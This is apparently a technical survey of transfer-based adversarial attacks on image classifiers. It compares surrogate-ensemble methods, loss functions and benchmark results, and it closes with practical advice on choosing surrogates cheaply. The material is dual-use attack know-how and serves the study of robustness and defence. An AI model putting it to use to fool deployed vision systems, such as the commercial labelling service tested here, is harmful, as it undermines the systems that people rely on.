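Attacking several surrogates at once can make adversarial examples transfer better to other models. Wang and colleagues ran MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone and then on four convolutional networks together, with the same perturbation budget of 16/255. The average success rate across all four transformer-based victims rose from 22.8 to 54.4 per cent. It rose from 14.5 to 32.2 per cent on ViT and from 28.1 to 65.3 per cent on Swin.

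Averaging over several networks and averaging over neighbouring images have partly the same effect. GRA, which samples points around the image, averaged 63.0 per cent on these four victims with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate. An attacker can also do both, but using K surrogates multiplies the number of gradient computations by K.

The gain extends beyond everyday photographs to medical images. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) compared seven attacks on medical image classifiers. The ensemble attack fooled victims 92.3 per cent of the time, while the other six succeeded between 80.5 and 81.4 per cent of the time. Those rates are very high for single surrogates and left the ensemble little room to improve.

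### Combining logits, probabilities or losses

Liu and colleagues average the surrogates' probabilities in their objective. An attacker can also average the losses, or average the logits and apply softmax once to the result. Dong and colleagues compared all three methods and recommended averaging the logits. They argue that logits express the logarithmic relationships between a network's predictions, so their average preserves more detail of each output.

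The choice of what to average also changes how much each surrogate counts. For example, an untargeted attack might use two surrogates with two classes, where surrogate A gives the true class a probability p of 0.99 and surrogate B gives it 0.60. Each surrogate's probabilities depend only on its margin m, the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other, and the gradient of its cross-entropy loss is −(1 − p)∇m. Averaging the losses gives A's margin a weight of 0.01 and B's a weight of 0.40, so B counts forty times as much. Averaging the probabilities multiplies each weight by p, which lowers the ratio to about 24 to 1. Averaging the logits gives both margins the same weight.

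The surrogate furthest from being fooled therefore has the least influence under the first two methods. The average is also close to B's gradient alone, so the attack loses most of the benefit of using two surrogates. Logit averaging removes the differences caused by confidence, though it can still weight the networks unevenly if one's margin is steeper than another's.

Dong and colleagues tested this on four normally trained networks. They held out each in turn and attacked the other three with ten steps of MI-FGSM and a budget of 16 levels. The second column of the table gives the best rate any of the three achieved alone.

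| Victim | Best single surrogate | Three, losses averaged | Three, probabilities averaged | Three, logits averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 69.8% | 81.9% | 83.3% | 87.9% |
| Inception-v4 | 62.1% | 72.5% | 77.4% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 54.9% | 70.8% | 73.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.6% | 65.2% | 67.0% | 69.6% |

Combining the surrogates' logits worked best against every victim, and it also worked best under FGSM and I-FGSM. But most of the gain comes from using three surrogates rather than one. Even the worst method of combining them beat the best single surrogate by at least 10 points.

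The same experiment supports the view that iterative attacks overfit to their surrogate. I-FGSM had transferred worse than FGSM in ten of twelve pairs of networks when it used one surrogate, but it transferred better to every victim when it used three. On Inception-v3, its success rate with averaged logits was 72.1 per cent, against 45.7 for FGSM. A perturbation that must fit three networks is less able to exploit the peculiarities of any one, so additional steps now help. Adding momentum to I-FGSM still raised its success rate by 16 to 26 percentage points.

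In a targeted attack, averaging probabilities also favours the wrong surrogates, because the weight pₖ is now the probability of the target class and is largest for the surrogates that the attack has already fooled. If three surrogates give the target class a probability near 1 and the fourth gives it almost 0, the average is 0.75 and the loss only 0.29. The fourth surrogate then hardly affects the gradient. Liu and colleagues noted that their objective does not force any individual surrogate to choose the target class, and some of their surrogates chose it for as few as 63 per cent of the images. When Wang and colleagues ran a targeted version of this attack, three of the surrogates assigned about 99 per cent of the images to the target class, but VGG-16 assigned only 40.4 per cent.

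### Adversarially trained victims and the 2017 competition

Attacks from one surrogate had mostly failed against networks with ensemble adversarial training. This defence trains a network on adversarial images generated from other, fixed networks as well as from the network itself. Dong and colleagues considered these models the most robust then available for ImageNet. They attacked three of them with 20 steps of MI-FGSM, averaging the logits of six surrogates each time. The attacks succeeded in 37.6, 40.3 and 23.3 per cent of cases, compared with 26.1, 21.7 and 15.7 per cent for the best single surrogate at ten steps.

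This improvement could also come from the choice of surrogates, because the six included the other two adversarially trained networks, which may share more with the victim than ordinary networks do. The ensemble's advantage largely vanished under an L2 budget that allowed a root-mean-square change of 16 levels. Attacks on six surrogates fooled the three defended networks on 59.8, 66.5 and 56.4 per cent of images, compared with 62.7, 57.7 and 58.8 per cent for attacks on Inception-ResNet-v2 alone.

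Dong and colleagues report that they used this method to win both attack tracks of a 2017 contest hosted by the machine-learning conference NIPS. The contest had one track for untargeted attacks, one for targeted attacks and one for defences. The organisers supplied 5,000 images similar to those of ImageNet, set budgets between 4 and 16 levels, and ran the images from every attack through every defence. Dong and colleagues' untargeted entry averaged the logits of eight networks, four of them adversarially trained, and took ten steps.

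Their targeted entry used five networks and 20 steps for budgets of 8 levels or more, but only two networks and 40 steps for smaller budgets. This fits the 1/√K result, since each additional surrogate reduces a step's effect on the others. That reduction matters when the budget is small and the attack must reach a particular class.

An attack could win the targeted track without a high absolute success rate. In a separate experiment with six surrogates and a budget of 48 levels, three times the usual, the winning attack made normally trained victims choose the target class for 11.4 to 17.6 per cent of images. For adversarially trained victims the rate was below 1 per cent, which Dong and colleagues left as an open problem.

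### More steps and another loss

By 2020 several research groups had concluded that targeted transfer required much more elaborate methods, such as training a separate image generator for every target class. Zhao, Liu and Larson argued in *On Success and Simplicity* (2020) that the simple attacks had failed because researchers stopped them too early. Most researchers had run them for no more than 20 steps, a habit carried over from untargeted attacks, which converge quickly.

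They also blamed the loss. Write z for a network's logits, t for the target class and p for the probabilities. The cross-entropy loss for the target class is

J = −z_t + log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

and its derivative with respect to the logit z_t is p_t − 1. At the start of the attack p_t is close to 0 and the derivative is close to −1. When the surrogate gives the target class a probability of 0.999, the derivative has shrunk to −0.001. An iterative attack reaches this point on the surrogate within a few steps, long before the victim is convinced. Zhao and colleagues therefore dropped the softmax and used the logit itself, J = −z_t. Its derivative is −1 throughout, so the attack can go on raising the target class's score.

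They tested both losses on 1,000 ImageNet-like images with a budget of 16 levels. All the attacks combined momentum with the random resizing of DIM and the blurred gradients of TIM. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the targeted success rates were:

| Victim | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit, 20 steps | Logit, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
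| VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |

The extra steps help both losses, but help the logit loss far more. The values in the first column are also much higher than any Liu and colleagues had obtained from one surrogate. Random resizing (DIM) explains most of that difference. Zhao and colleagues found that DIM on its own produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or TIM on its own did little. Momentum steadies the path of the attack, but it can't make its direction towards the target class more accurate.

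The choice of surrogate mattered as much as the loss. Logit attacks computed on VGG-16 reached at most 13.2 per cent on other networks, and those computed on Inception-v3 reached at most 5.3 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are better surrogates because their skip connections let signals bypass some layers.

### Is the vanishing gradient to blame?

The shrinking-gradient explanation is incomplete. These attacks move every pixel up or down by a fixed amount according to a sign, and momentum divides each gradient by its L1 norm before adding it to the sum, so a gradient a thousand times smaller produces the same step. The gradient's size matters only when rounding errors dominate, which in 32-bit arithmetic happens once the target logit leads by about 17.

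The two losses do differ in direction. The full gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

∇J = (1 − p_t) · [ −∇z_t + Σ qⱼ∇zⱼ ]

where the sum runs over all other classes and qⱼ = pⱼ/(1 − p_t) is the share of class j in the remaining probability. The factor in front disappears when the attack takes the sign. Inside the brackets, cross-entropy raises the target logit and at the same time lowers the logits of its closest rivals. The logit loss only does the former. Since the closest rivals depend on the surrogate, pushing against them may be part of what fails to transfer.

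Later work on the margin between the target logit and the others partly supports this. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the logits of 50 adversarial images during attacks on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy the margin grew rapidly in the first few steps, while under the logit loss it kept growing, and those images transferred much better to VGG-16. But the logit loss also raised the scores of other wrong classes considerably. One of several corrections the paper proposed uses cross-entropy but first divides all logits by a constant. This delays p_t's approach to 1 and spreads the shares qⱼ over more rivals, so the attack no longer concentrates on one or two.

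The best correction varied with the surrogate. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) normalised the logits instead of using fixed corrections and reported higher success rates than with the logit loss. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, however, the earlier corrections did no better than the plain logit loss, with averages of 14.5 and 14.8 per cent. A wide margin on the surrogate evidently helps, but it is unclear which loss best produces one.

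When an attacker averages the losses of several surrogates, the size of each surrogate's gradient matters because normalisation comes after the averaging. Under cross-entropy, a surrogate that already gives the target class a probability of 0.999 contributes almost nothing, so the ensemble effectively shrinks as the attack proceeds. Under the logit loss, all surrogates keep contributing.

### Targeted attacks with several surrogates

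When Zhao and colleagues combined surrogates, the advantage of the logit loss over cross-entropy depended on whether the victim had close relatives among them. They first used a set of six networks in which every network had close relatives, holding out one at a time as the victim. After 100 steps, the average success rate was 87.7 per cent with cross-entropy and 88.1 per cent with the logit loss. The logit loss did much better than cross-entropy when the victim had no relatives among the surrogates. Both losses gained a great deal from the additional surrogates, although Inception-v3 remained the hardest victim.

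The number of steps could even reverse the ranking of two losses. Po+Trip, a loss designed to make gradients grow during the attack, beat cross-entropy by 56.8 to 51.6 per cent after 20 steps in the first experiment, but lost to it after 100. Comparing attacks before they converge therefore gives little evidence of which is better.

Using several surrogates helps more when the perturbation budget is smaller. With a set of ten target classes and a budget of 16 levels, the logit attack made DenseNet-121 choose the target class for 75.9 per cent of images when computed on ResNet-50, and for 99.4 per cent when computed on four ResNets of different depths. With a budget of 8 levels, using the four ResNets instead of one raised the rate from 44.5 to 92.6 per cent. The gradients of the ResNets that Liu and colleagues measured had cosines of only 0.03 to 0.04 with each other, so even networks from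 one family had mostly unshared gradients, which averaging could reduce.

Success also depends on which class the attacker targets. Zhao and colleagues ranked the classes by their scores on the original image. When the target class ranked second, attacks using cross-entropy succeeded on 89.9 per cent of images and those using the logit loss on 83.8 per cent. When it ranked last, the rates were 25.1 and 52.8 per cent. Results for arbitrary target classes therefore overstate how often an attacker can reach the lowest-ranked ones.

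Finally, the researchers sent 100 images computed on four networks to Google's image-labelling service. The target class appeared among the returned labels for 18 per cent of images under the logit loss and 7 per cent under cross-entropy. This is a lenient measure, because the service could return up to ten labels and the researchers accepted similar classes. Each loss removed the true label from the list for 51 per cent of images, so making the service return a chosen label was still much harder than making it miss the true one.

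### Targeted transfer in 2026

The benchmark of Wang and colleagues includes targeted attacks with 300 steps and a budget of 16/255. For attacks on ResNet-50, it gives these rates on five victims:

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| CFM | 54.2% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 0.2% |
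| Everywhere | 64.2% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 54.7% | 0.2% |
| L2T | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 0.2% |

CFM randomly mixes features of clean images into the surrogate's internal layers during the attack. Everywhere works on many small regions of the image, so that the target class appears in whichever regions the victim relies on. L2T is an input-transformation attack designed for untargeted use. In Wang and colleagues' results, L2T beats Everywhere on all four ordinary victims in this table and matches it on the adversarially trained one, although they describe Everywhere as the state of the art and conclude that specialised attacks generally do better than untargeted ones.

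The figures for the logit loss are probably too low. That attack reached only 57.2 per cent on ResNet-50 itself, whereas Zhao and colleagues obtained a higher figure on a victim, VGG-16. The benchmark adds new losses to MI-FGSM by default, so the logit attack may have run without the random resizing that it depends on.

Attacking several surrogates achieves little without such transformations. The plain ensemble attack fooled three of its surrogates almost every time, but no transformer assigned even 1 per cent of its images to the target class. Other ensemble attacks in the same comparison did badly even on their own surrogates, which suggests that their settings were poorly chosen. Zhao and colleagues had shown that ensembles with transformations work well on convolutional victims. A separate line of work weights the surrogates adaptively or generates new ones from a single network.

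Targeted transfer against ordinary networks used to fail almost every time but now usually works, even from one surrogate. On the adversarially trained network, however, every targeted attack except OPS had a success rate of 0.3 per cent or less. OPS is listed at 45.2 per cent, so far above the rest that the figure may include every wrong answer, not only the targeted one.

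## How do newer attacks find directions that surrogates share?

The ensemble attacks of 2016 and 2017 combine their surrogates with fixed, equal weights. Later attacks also use several surrogates but combine their gradients differently, because an average can hide the attack's effect on individual surrogates.

### What averaging loses

Suppose an image has two pixels and an attacker uses two surrogates, A with input gradient (6, 1) and B with input gradient (−1, 2). The average gradient is (2.5, 1.5). To first order, a step of length 1 in that direction raises A's loss by 5.66 and B's by only 0.17. A dominates the average because its gradient is longer, which has little to do with how well A represents an unknown victim. If the attacker first scales both gradients to length 1, a step of length 1 along the new average raises A's loss by 3.61 and B's by 1.33.

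Scaling doesn't settle the conflict over the first pixel, where an increase hurts A but helps B. Some cancellation is useful because it removes the parts of the gradients that the networks don't share. But in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from Liu and colleagues (2016), found that there can be too much cancellation. They ran MI-FGSM on up to 30 networks. The more networks they added, the closer the averaged gradient came to zero after ten steps, and they concluded that the attack stalls.

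MI-FGSM ignores the gradient's length, so it can still take a step when the surrogates' average gradient is short, but that step's direction may do little to help the attack. Where the average gradient is zero, each surrogate's own gradient can still be large, and to first order any step that helps the attack on one surrogate hurts it by the same total amount on the others.

### SVRE: correcting for the choice of surrogate

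*Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adapts a method used to train networks. Training estimates the gradient over a whole dataset from a few random examples, so the estimates vary. The method reduces this variation by correcting each estimate with a full gradient computed slightly earlier. The paper's attack, SVRE, applies the same correction with surrogates in place of training examples.

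At each step SVRE computes the average gradient ḡ of all surrogates at the current image xₜ. It then makes a copy x̃ of the image and moves the copy in many small steps, each using one randomly chosen surrogate k:

g̃ = ∇Jₖ(x̃) − ∇Jₖ(xₜ) + ḡ

On the first small step, x̃ equals xₜ, so the first two terms cancel and g̃ is the average gradient, whichever surrogate was picked. After that, g̃ is the average plus the change in surrogate k's gradient between xₜ and x̃. Suppose two surrogates have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2) at xₜ, and the first one's gradient at x̃ is (1.8, 0.1). Used alone, that gradient would move the copy almost entirely along the first pixel. The corrected gradient is (0.8, 1.1), which still reflects both surrogates. After the small steps, the attack discards the copy and moves the real image along the accumulated corrected gradients, again with momentum.

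Xiong and colleagues compared SVRE with logit averaging on 1,000 ImageNet-like images, using ten steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255, and report that SVRE transferred clearly better. The comparison favours SVRE because each of its ten steps includes four small steps per surrogate, and so needs at least five times as many gradients as plain averaging. Some of the gain may come from exploring the neighbourhood of the image, which also helps attacks with one surrogate.

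Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks*, tested SVRE on 16 ordinary ImageNet classifiers and eight adversarially trained ones. Their published success rates average 88.6 per cent for SVRE, compared with 82.1 per cent for MI-FGSM, on the ordinary classifiers, and 43.4 per cent compared with 37.2 per cent on the adversarially trained ones.

### AdaEA: weights that change during the attack

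AdaEA, which Bin Chen and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the equal weights with adaptive ones:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(w₁g₁ + … + w_K g_K)

Here gₖ is surrogate k's gradient, and the weights w change during the attack. Surrogates that contribute more to the attack's effectiveness get larger weights, and a second component reduces the disparity between the gradients.

Results for AdaEA vary widely. In *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked two small convolutional networks and two small vision transformers together, with a budget of 8/255. On eight other ImageNet models, AdaEA's mean was 38.3 per cent, against 18.4 for plain averaging. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, Li, He and colleagues used the same four surrogate architectures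 with a budget of 16/255 and found almost no difference between the two methods. AdaEA reached 52.1 per cent on convolutional victims and 38.4 on transformers, against 52.4 and 37.6 for plain averaging.

Adaptive weights can also let one surrogate dominate, which they are meant to prevent. When Wang and colleagues ran AdaEA as a targeted attack in their 2026 benchmark, the surrogate Inception-v3 assigned 78.2 per cent of the images to the target class, while the surrogate VGG-16 assigned only 0.5 per cent to it. This gap is consistent with the weights having settled on a single network, but poor settings could also cause it.

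### The common-weakness attack

In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Huanran Chen and colleagues looked for images that are close to the best attack on every surrogate at once. Consider a targeted attack, which lowers the loss. Let pᵢ be the point nearest to x where surrogate i's loss is lowest. The gradient there is zero, so near pᵢ the loss is roughly

Jᵢ(x) ≈ Jᵢ(pᵢ) + ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ)

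where Hᵢ, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and measures how sharply the loss curves. The attack minimises the average of these expressions. Besides lowering the minima themselves, it can do so by finding flat regions, where Hᵢ is small, or regions where the surrogates' optima lie close together.

Suppose two surrogates' losses depend on a single pixel and are lowest at 0 and 2, both with a curvature of 4. Their average loss is lowest at 1, where the two gradients, 4 and −4, cancel, but each loss is still ½ · 4 · 1² = 2 above its minimum. If the curvature were 1, each loss would be 0.5 above its minimum. If the curvature were still 4 but the optima were only 0.5 apart, each would be 0.125 above.

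For flatness, the attack uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes the gradient at a nearby point where the attack does worse, much as RAP does with one surrogate. To bring the optima together, it encourages the surrogates' gradients to point the same way. Computing that objective directly would require second derivatives, but the attack gets them almost free by visiting the surrogates in turn. For an untargeted attack the rule is

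xⁱ = xⁱ⁻¹ + β · gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖₂

with gᵢ computed at the point just reached. The image then moves according to the total displacement of the round.

This works because the attack computes the second surrogate's gradient after a step along the first one's, which changes the second gradient by about βH₂g₁/‖g₁‖₂. The dot product g₁·g₂ rises fastest in the direction H₁g₂ + H₂g₁. The change points along the second term, H₂g₁, and visiting the surrogates in the opposite order gives a change along the first. On average over random orders, the round therefore moves the image partly towards places where the gradients agree.

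Zhang and colleagues derive this effect for the cosine, leaving out a correction that is small when the gradients are nearly orthogonal, as they usually are on ImageNet. They point out that the step size β fixes the balance between raising the losses and aligning the gradients. Their own variant, the similar-target method, separates the two and lets the attacker set each weight. These are the averages of their published success rates:

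| Attack | 16 ordinary victims | 8 adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 82.1% | 37.2% |
| SVRE | 88.6% | 43.4% |
| Common weakness, flatness part only | 88.2% | 43.4% |
| Common weakness, alignment part only | 96.1% | 74.7% |
| Common weakness, both parts | 96.1% | 75.1% |
| Similar target | 96.3% | 76.0% |

Almost all of the gain comes from the alignment part. But that part also scales every gradient to length 1, which by itself stops one surrogate from dominating, and the table has no row for scaling alone. Huanran Chen also co-wrote both the similar-target paper and the scaling study, so neither independently tests the common-weakness attack.

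### HEAT: extracting directions from a matrix of gradients

Ma and colleagues call their attack HEAT. It stacks the surrogates' gradients as the rows of a matrix G and applies singular value decomposition. The first singular direction v₁ is the unit vector for which the sum of squares (g₁·v)² + (g₂·v)² + … is largest, and the first singular value σ₁ is the square root of that sum. The second direction is the best one orthogonal to the first, and so on. HEAT keeps as many directions as it needs for their singular values to make up 70 per cent of the total, then adds them up:

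V = σ₁v₁ + … + σₖvₖ

Two surrogates might have the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) for a two-pixel image. The squared entries sum to 9 + 9 = 18 for the first pixel and 1 + 1 = 2 for the second. The cross term, 3·1 + 3·(−1), is zero, so the singular directions lie along the two pixel axes. The singular values are √18 ≈ 4.24 and √2 ≈ 1.41. The first makes up 75 per cent of their sum, so HEAT keeps only v₁ = (1, 0). A step along v₁ raises both losses equally. The plain average of the gradients, (3, 0), points the same way.

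Reversing the second gradient, to (−3, 1), changes neither the squares nor the zero cross term, so the decomposition stays the same. But a step along the first pixel now raises one surrogate's loss by as much as it lowers the other's. A step along the plain average, (0, 1), raises both losses, but HEAT discards that direction. The decomposition finds directions to which the surrogates are sensitive, whether or not their gradients have the same sign along them. It also doesn't determine the sign of each direction, because −v₁ fits as well as v₁, and Ma and colleagues don't say how they choose.

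The surrogates' gradients are probably rarely opposed, but they are normally close to orthogonal. For four gradients of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.02, the largest singular value is 1.03 and the other three are each 0.99. The first singular direction is the same as the plain average's. The 70 per cent rule keeps two more directions, which carry only differences between the surrogates, so the sum V has a cosine of just 0.59 with the average. By this calculation, the decomposition should do worse than averaging.

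HEAT uses V only for a trial step. It then recomputes the surrogates' gradients at the trial image and adds them with adaptive weights. One weight is large for a surrogate if an image made on it alone also raises the other surrogates' losses. A second weight depends on the surrogate's loss at the trial image and on its alignment with the other surrogates. Ma and colleagues say that closer alignment increases the alignment factor, but their formula divides by the average cosine, so closer alignment decreases it.

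They nevertheless report the best average results of the four methods they compared:

| Test | Plain average | SVRE | AdaEA | HEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 18.4% | 25.7% | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.7% | 61.6% |
| CIFAR-10, I-FGSM | 16.9% | 30.1% | 34.8% | 45.4% |
| CIFAR-10, MI-FGSM | 44.6% | 60.5% | 59.7% | 63.1% |

In a test that added HEAT's components one at a time on CIFAR-10, the decomposition alone raised the success rate from 13.0 to 31.7 per cent, which the calculation above can't explain. Momentum provides much of the same gain with less computation. It raises plain averaging's success rate from 16.9 to 44.6 per cent, almost the rate HEAT reaches without momentum. With momentum, HEAT's lead over SVRE shrinks to less than 3 percentage points.

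### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues compared eight untargeted ensemble attacks, not including HEAT, under the same conditions, with ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates. Their published averages include the four surrogates, so the last two columns below give averages for the four transformers and for all nine victims that were not surrogates (the transformers and five defences).

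| Attack | Published average | Transformers | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 66.8% | 54.4% | 52.2% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 54.2% | 51.4% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 54.1% | 52.6% |
| Common weakness | 59.7% | 39.7% | 43.2% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 55.3% | 51.7% |
| Ghost networks | 43.9% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| LGV | 58.8% | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| MBA | 74.1% | 71.0% | 63.0% |

SMER attacks the surrogates one by one and uses reinforcement learning to learn how much weight to give each one. Wang and colleagues conclude that SMER, SVRE, AdaEA and the common-weakness attack all outperform plain averaging, but in their own published figures only AdaEA has a higher average, by 0.3 points.

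The common-weakness attack's poor result contradicts the 14-point gain that Zhang and colleagues measured on ordinary victims. Its settings may have been a poor fit for the benchmark. It fooled the surrogate ResNet-50 on only 87.1 per cent of images, compared with at least 99.9 per cent for each of the other three surrogates. If the attack visits the surrogates in the order the benchmark lists them, ResNet-50 comes first, and the later steps may have partly undone the attack's effect on it.

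The last three attacks in the table make many surrogates from one network. Ghost networks are randomly altered copies of it. LGV continues training it at a high learning rate and collects the resulting versions. MBA fine-tunes it once to estimate a probability distribution over its weights, then draws networks from that distribution. These attacks evidently started from ResNet-50 alone, because ghost networks fooled Inception-v3 on only 51.6 per cent of images, far fewer than if it had been a surrogate. MBA still did better than using four different networks on every victim but one. In the targeted version, its success rate on the transformers averaged 41 per cent, while that of plain averaging stayed below 1 per cent.

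Sampling around the image can achieve a larger gain than MBA's lead over plain averaging. MEF, which seeks a high and even loss over a neighbourhood, averaged 81.6 per cent on the same four transformers with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate.

### Ghost networks and checkpoints

In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) created additional networks, called ghost networks, by randomly altering an existing one, which requires no further training. In a ResNet, each block adds its output F(x) to its input x. A ghost network replaces this sum with λx + F(x), where λ is drawn at random for each block, between 0.78 and 1.22 for ResNet-50. In networks without such connections, the method randomly switches off some units in every block. The researchers chose the strength of these changes so that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent. Ghost networks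 need no storage, and the attack can use a new one at every step.

With MI-FGSM, ResNet-50 and a budget of 8 levels, they obtained these average success rates on other networks:

| Surrogates | Gradients per step | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The original network | 1 | 29.4% |
| One ghost | 1 | 17.4% |
| Ten ghosts, one per step | 1 | 39.4% |
| Ten ghosts, all at every step | 10 | 44.5% |
| A hundred ghosts, ten per step | 10 | 50.6% |

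A single ghost is a worse surrogate than the original network, but ten used in succession beat the original by 10 points without any extra gradients. In a second experiment, with three gradients per step, three separately trained ResNet-50s reached 46.8 per cent, while 30 ghosts of one ResNet-50 reached 52.5 per cent. Using 30 ghosts of all three networks added less than 2 points. These averages include the original ResNet-50 as a victim.

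The researchers also applied ghosts to Dong and colleagues' winning entry in the 2017 competition, which raised its average success rate against the three best defences from 33.6 to 39.6 per cent.

Checkpoints, the versions of a network saved while it trains, can also serve as surrogates. Li, He and colleagues (2025) prefer checkpoints that have not yet overfitted. They measure overfitting by the gap between accuracy on the training images and on held-out images, and give each checkpoint an importance proportional to e^(−gap). They drop checkpoints with less than 60 per cent of the final accuracy, then keep the most important of the rest until these account for 98 per cent of the total importance. The attack averages the gradients of about 40 checkpoints at every step.

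On ImageNet, adversarial examples made with checkpoints of a single ResNet-18 fooled convolutional victims 89.1 per cent of the time, compared with 52.4 per cent for those made by plain averaging over four fully trained networks. Some of the gap comes from using ten times as many surrogates. When the attack drew four of the checkpoints at each step, the rate fell only to 82.1 per cent.

The quality of the surrogates must therefore matter too, and a test on CIFAR-10 supports this. Plain averaging over 40 fully trained networks, ten of each of four architectures, reached 98.2 per cent, while 40 checkpoints of one ResNet-18 reached 99.9 per cent. On ImageNet, adding the most overfitted checkpoints made the attack worse. This agrees with Demontis and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer better from surrogates fitted less closely to their training data.

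### Scaling to 64 surrogates

In the scaling study, Liu and colleagues collected 64 published networks, from AlexNet to recent transformers, and drew random sets of 1 to 64 from them. They attacked 100 images with a budget of 8/255, 40 steps and five target classes, using the common-weakness attack combined with random changes to the image's frequencies. On seven other classifiers, the targeted success rate followed

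success rate = a · log K + C

where K is the number of surrogates and a and C depend on the circumstances. Under this rule every doubling adds the same number of points. If going from one surrogate to 64 adds 30 points, each doubling adds five, so the last 32 surrogates contribute as much as the second one did alone. With small sets the results depended heavily on which networks came up.

The rule also held for victims with defences, even though the surrogates were all published networks without defences. Liu and colleagues report gains of more than 20 per cent against adversarially trained networks and more than 70 per cent against a denoising defence. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) also found that targeted attacks succeed more often as the ensemble grows from 4 to 10 to 20 networks, though its attack also queries the victim.

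The logarithmic fit is empirical, and it must eventually fail because no rate can exceed 100 per cent. Liu and colleagues also prove that the excess loss of the best perturbation for K surrogates, compared with the best one for all networks, shrinks like D/(2K), where D is the number of input values. That result assumes surrogates drawn independently from one distribution, and they say it isn't directly related to their measurements. For ImageNet, D/(2K) is still about 1,200 at K = 64, which is so large for a cross-entropy loss that the theorem doesn't usefully limit the excess loss at this scale.

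### Number or variety?

The experiments suggest that when surrogates and victim belong to the same family of architectures, the number and quality of the surrogates matter more than whether they were trained independently, as the ghosts and checkpoints show. Adding more surrogates from one family helps much less against victims from another. About 40 checkpoints of ResNet-18 fooled transformers on only 33.3 per cent of images, compared with 45.9 per cent for checkpoints of a small vision transformer and 61.8 per cent for the two sets together. The combined set also did slightly better on convolutional victims than ResNet-18 alone, fooling them on 91.1 per cent of images.

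With three convolutional networks as surrogates, HEAT fooled transformers 10.2 per cent of the time. When Ma and colleagues replaced one of the three with a small vision transformer, that rate rose to 26.8 per cent, while the rate on convolutional victims fell only from 28.1 to 26.6 per cent. But two vision transformers alone reached 58.2 per cent on transformer victims, compared with 47.0 per cent for a mixed set of four surrogates. Mixing architectures therefore helps mainly when the attacker does not know the victim's architecture, because an attacker who knows it does better with surrogates of a similar architecture.

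These methods differ far more in the computation they need than in their success rates. Over ten steps, a plain ensemble of four networks needs 40 gradients per image and SVRE needs at least 200. Ghosts used one at a time need 10, and 40 checkpoints need 400, or 40 if the attack draws four per step. An attack on 64 networks over 40 steps needs at least 2,560. With limited computing power, most attackers would probably do best to use one good surrogate from each major family and add ghost or checkpoint variants of each.

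## How are ensembles trained to have different gradients?

Attackers look for gradient directions that many networks share, so a defender can try to train networks that share few of them. An ensemble usually classifies an image by averaging its members' probabilities, so fooling one member may not be enough. If two of three members give the true class a probability of 0.9 and the third gives it 0.01, the average is still 0.60. An attacker usually needs one perturbation that fools several members at once, which should be difficult if their input gradients point in different directions.

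Ordinary training doesn't produce ensemble members with different gradients. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ensembles of small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with adversarial examples made on other ordinarily trained ensembles. With a perturbation budget of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, accuracy fell from 93.9 to 9.6 per cent for three members and from 94.4 to 9.7 per cent for eight, so adding ordinary members barely changed accuracy under attack. The best-known methods for making members differ date from 2019 to 2021.

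### Three measures of robustness

Papers on these diversified ensembles report three easily confused measures. Transfer between members is how often perturbations computed on one member succeed against another. Robustness to outside surrogates is the ensemble's accuracy on adversarial images computed on models that the attacker trained separately. White-box robustness is the ensemble's accuracy when the attacker follows the gradient of its combined output.

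Low transfer between members does not guarantee that the ensemble resists attacks transferred from an outside surrogate or white-box attacks. Suppose two members have the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. To first order, a perturbation along one member's gradient has no effect on the other member. But an outside surrogate with the gradient (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both members, and a white-box attacker can compute the same direction by adding the members' gradients.

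### ADP: disagreeing about the wrong answer

An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities can be right even when every member is wrong. Suppose each of three members gives the true class a probability of 0.4 and some wrong class 0.6. If the wrong class is the same for all three, the ensemble is wrong too. If it is different for each, every wrong class averages 0.2 and the ensemble picks the true class, which averages 0.4.

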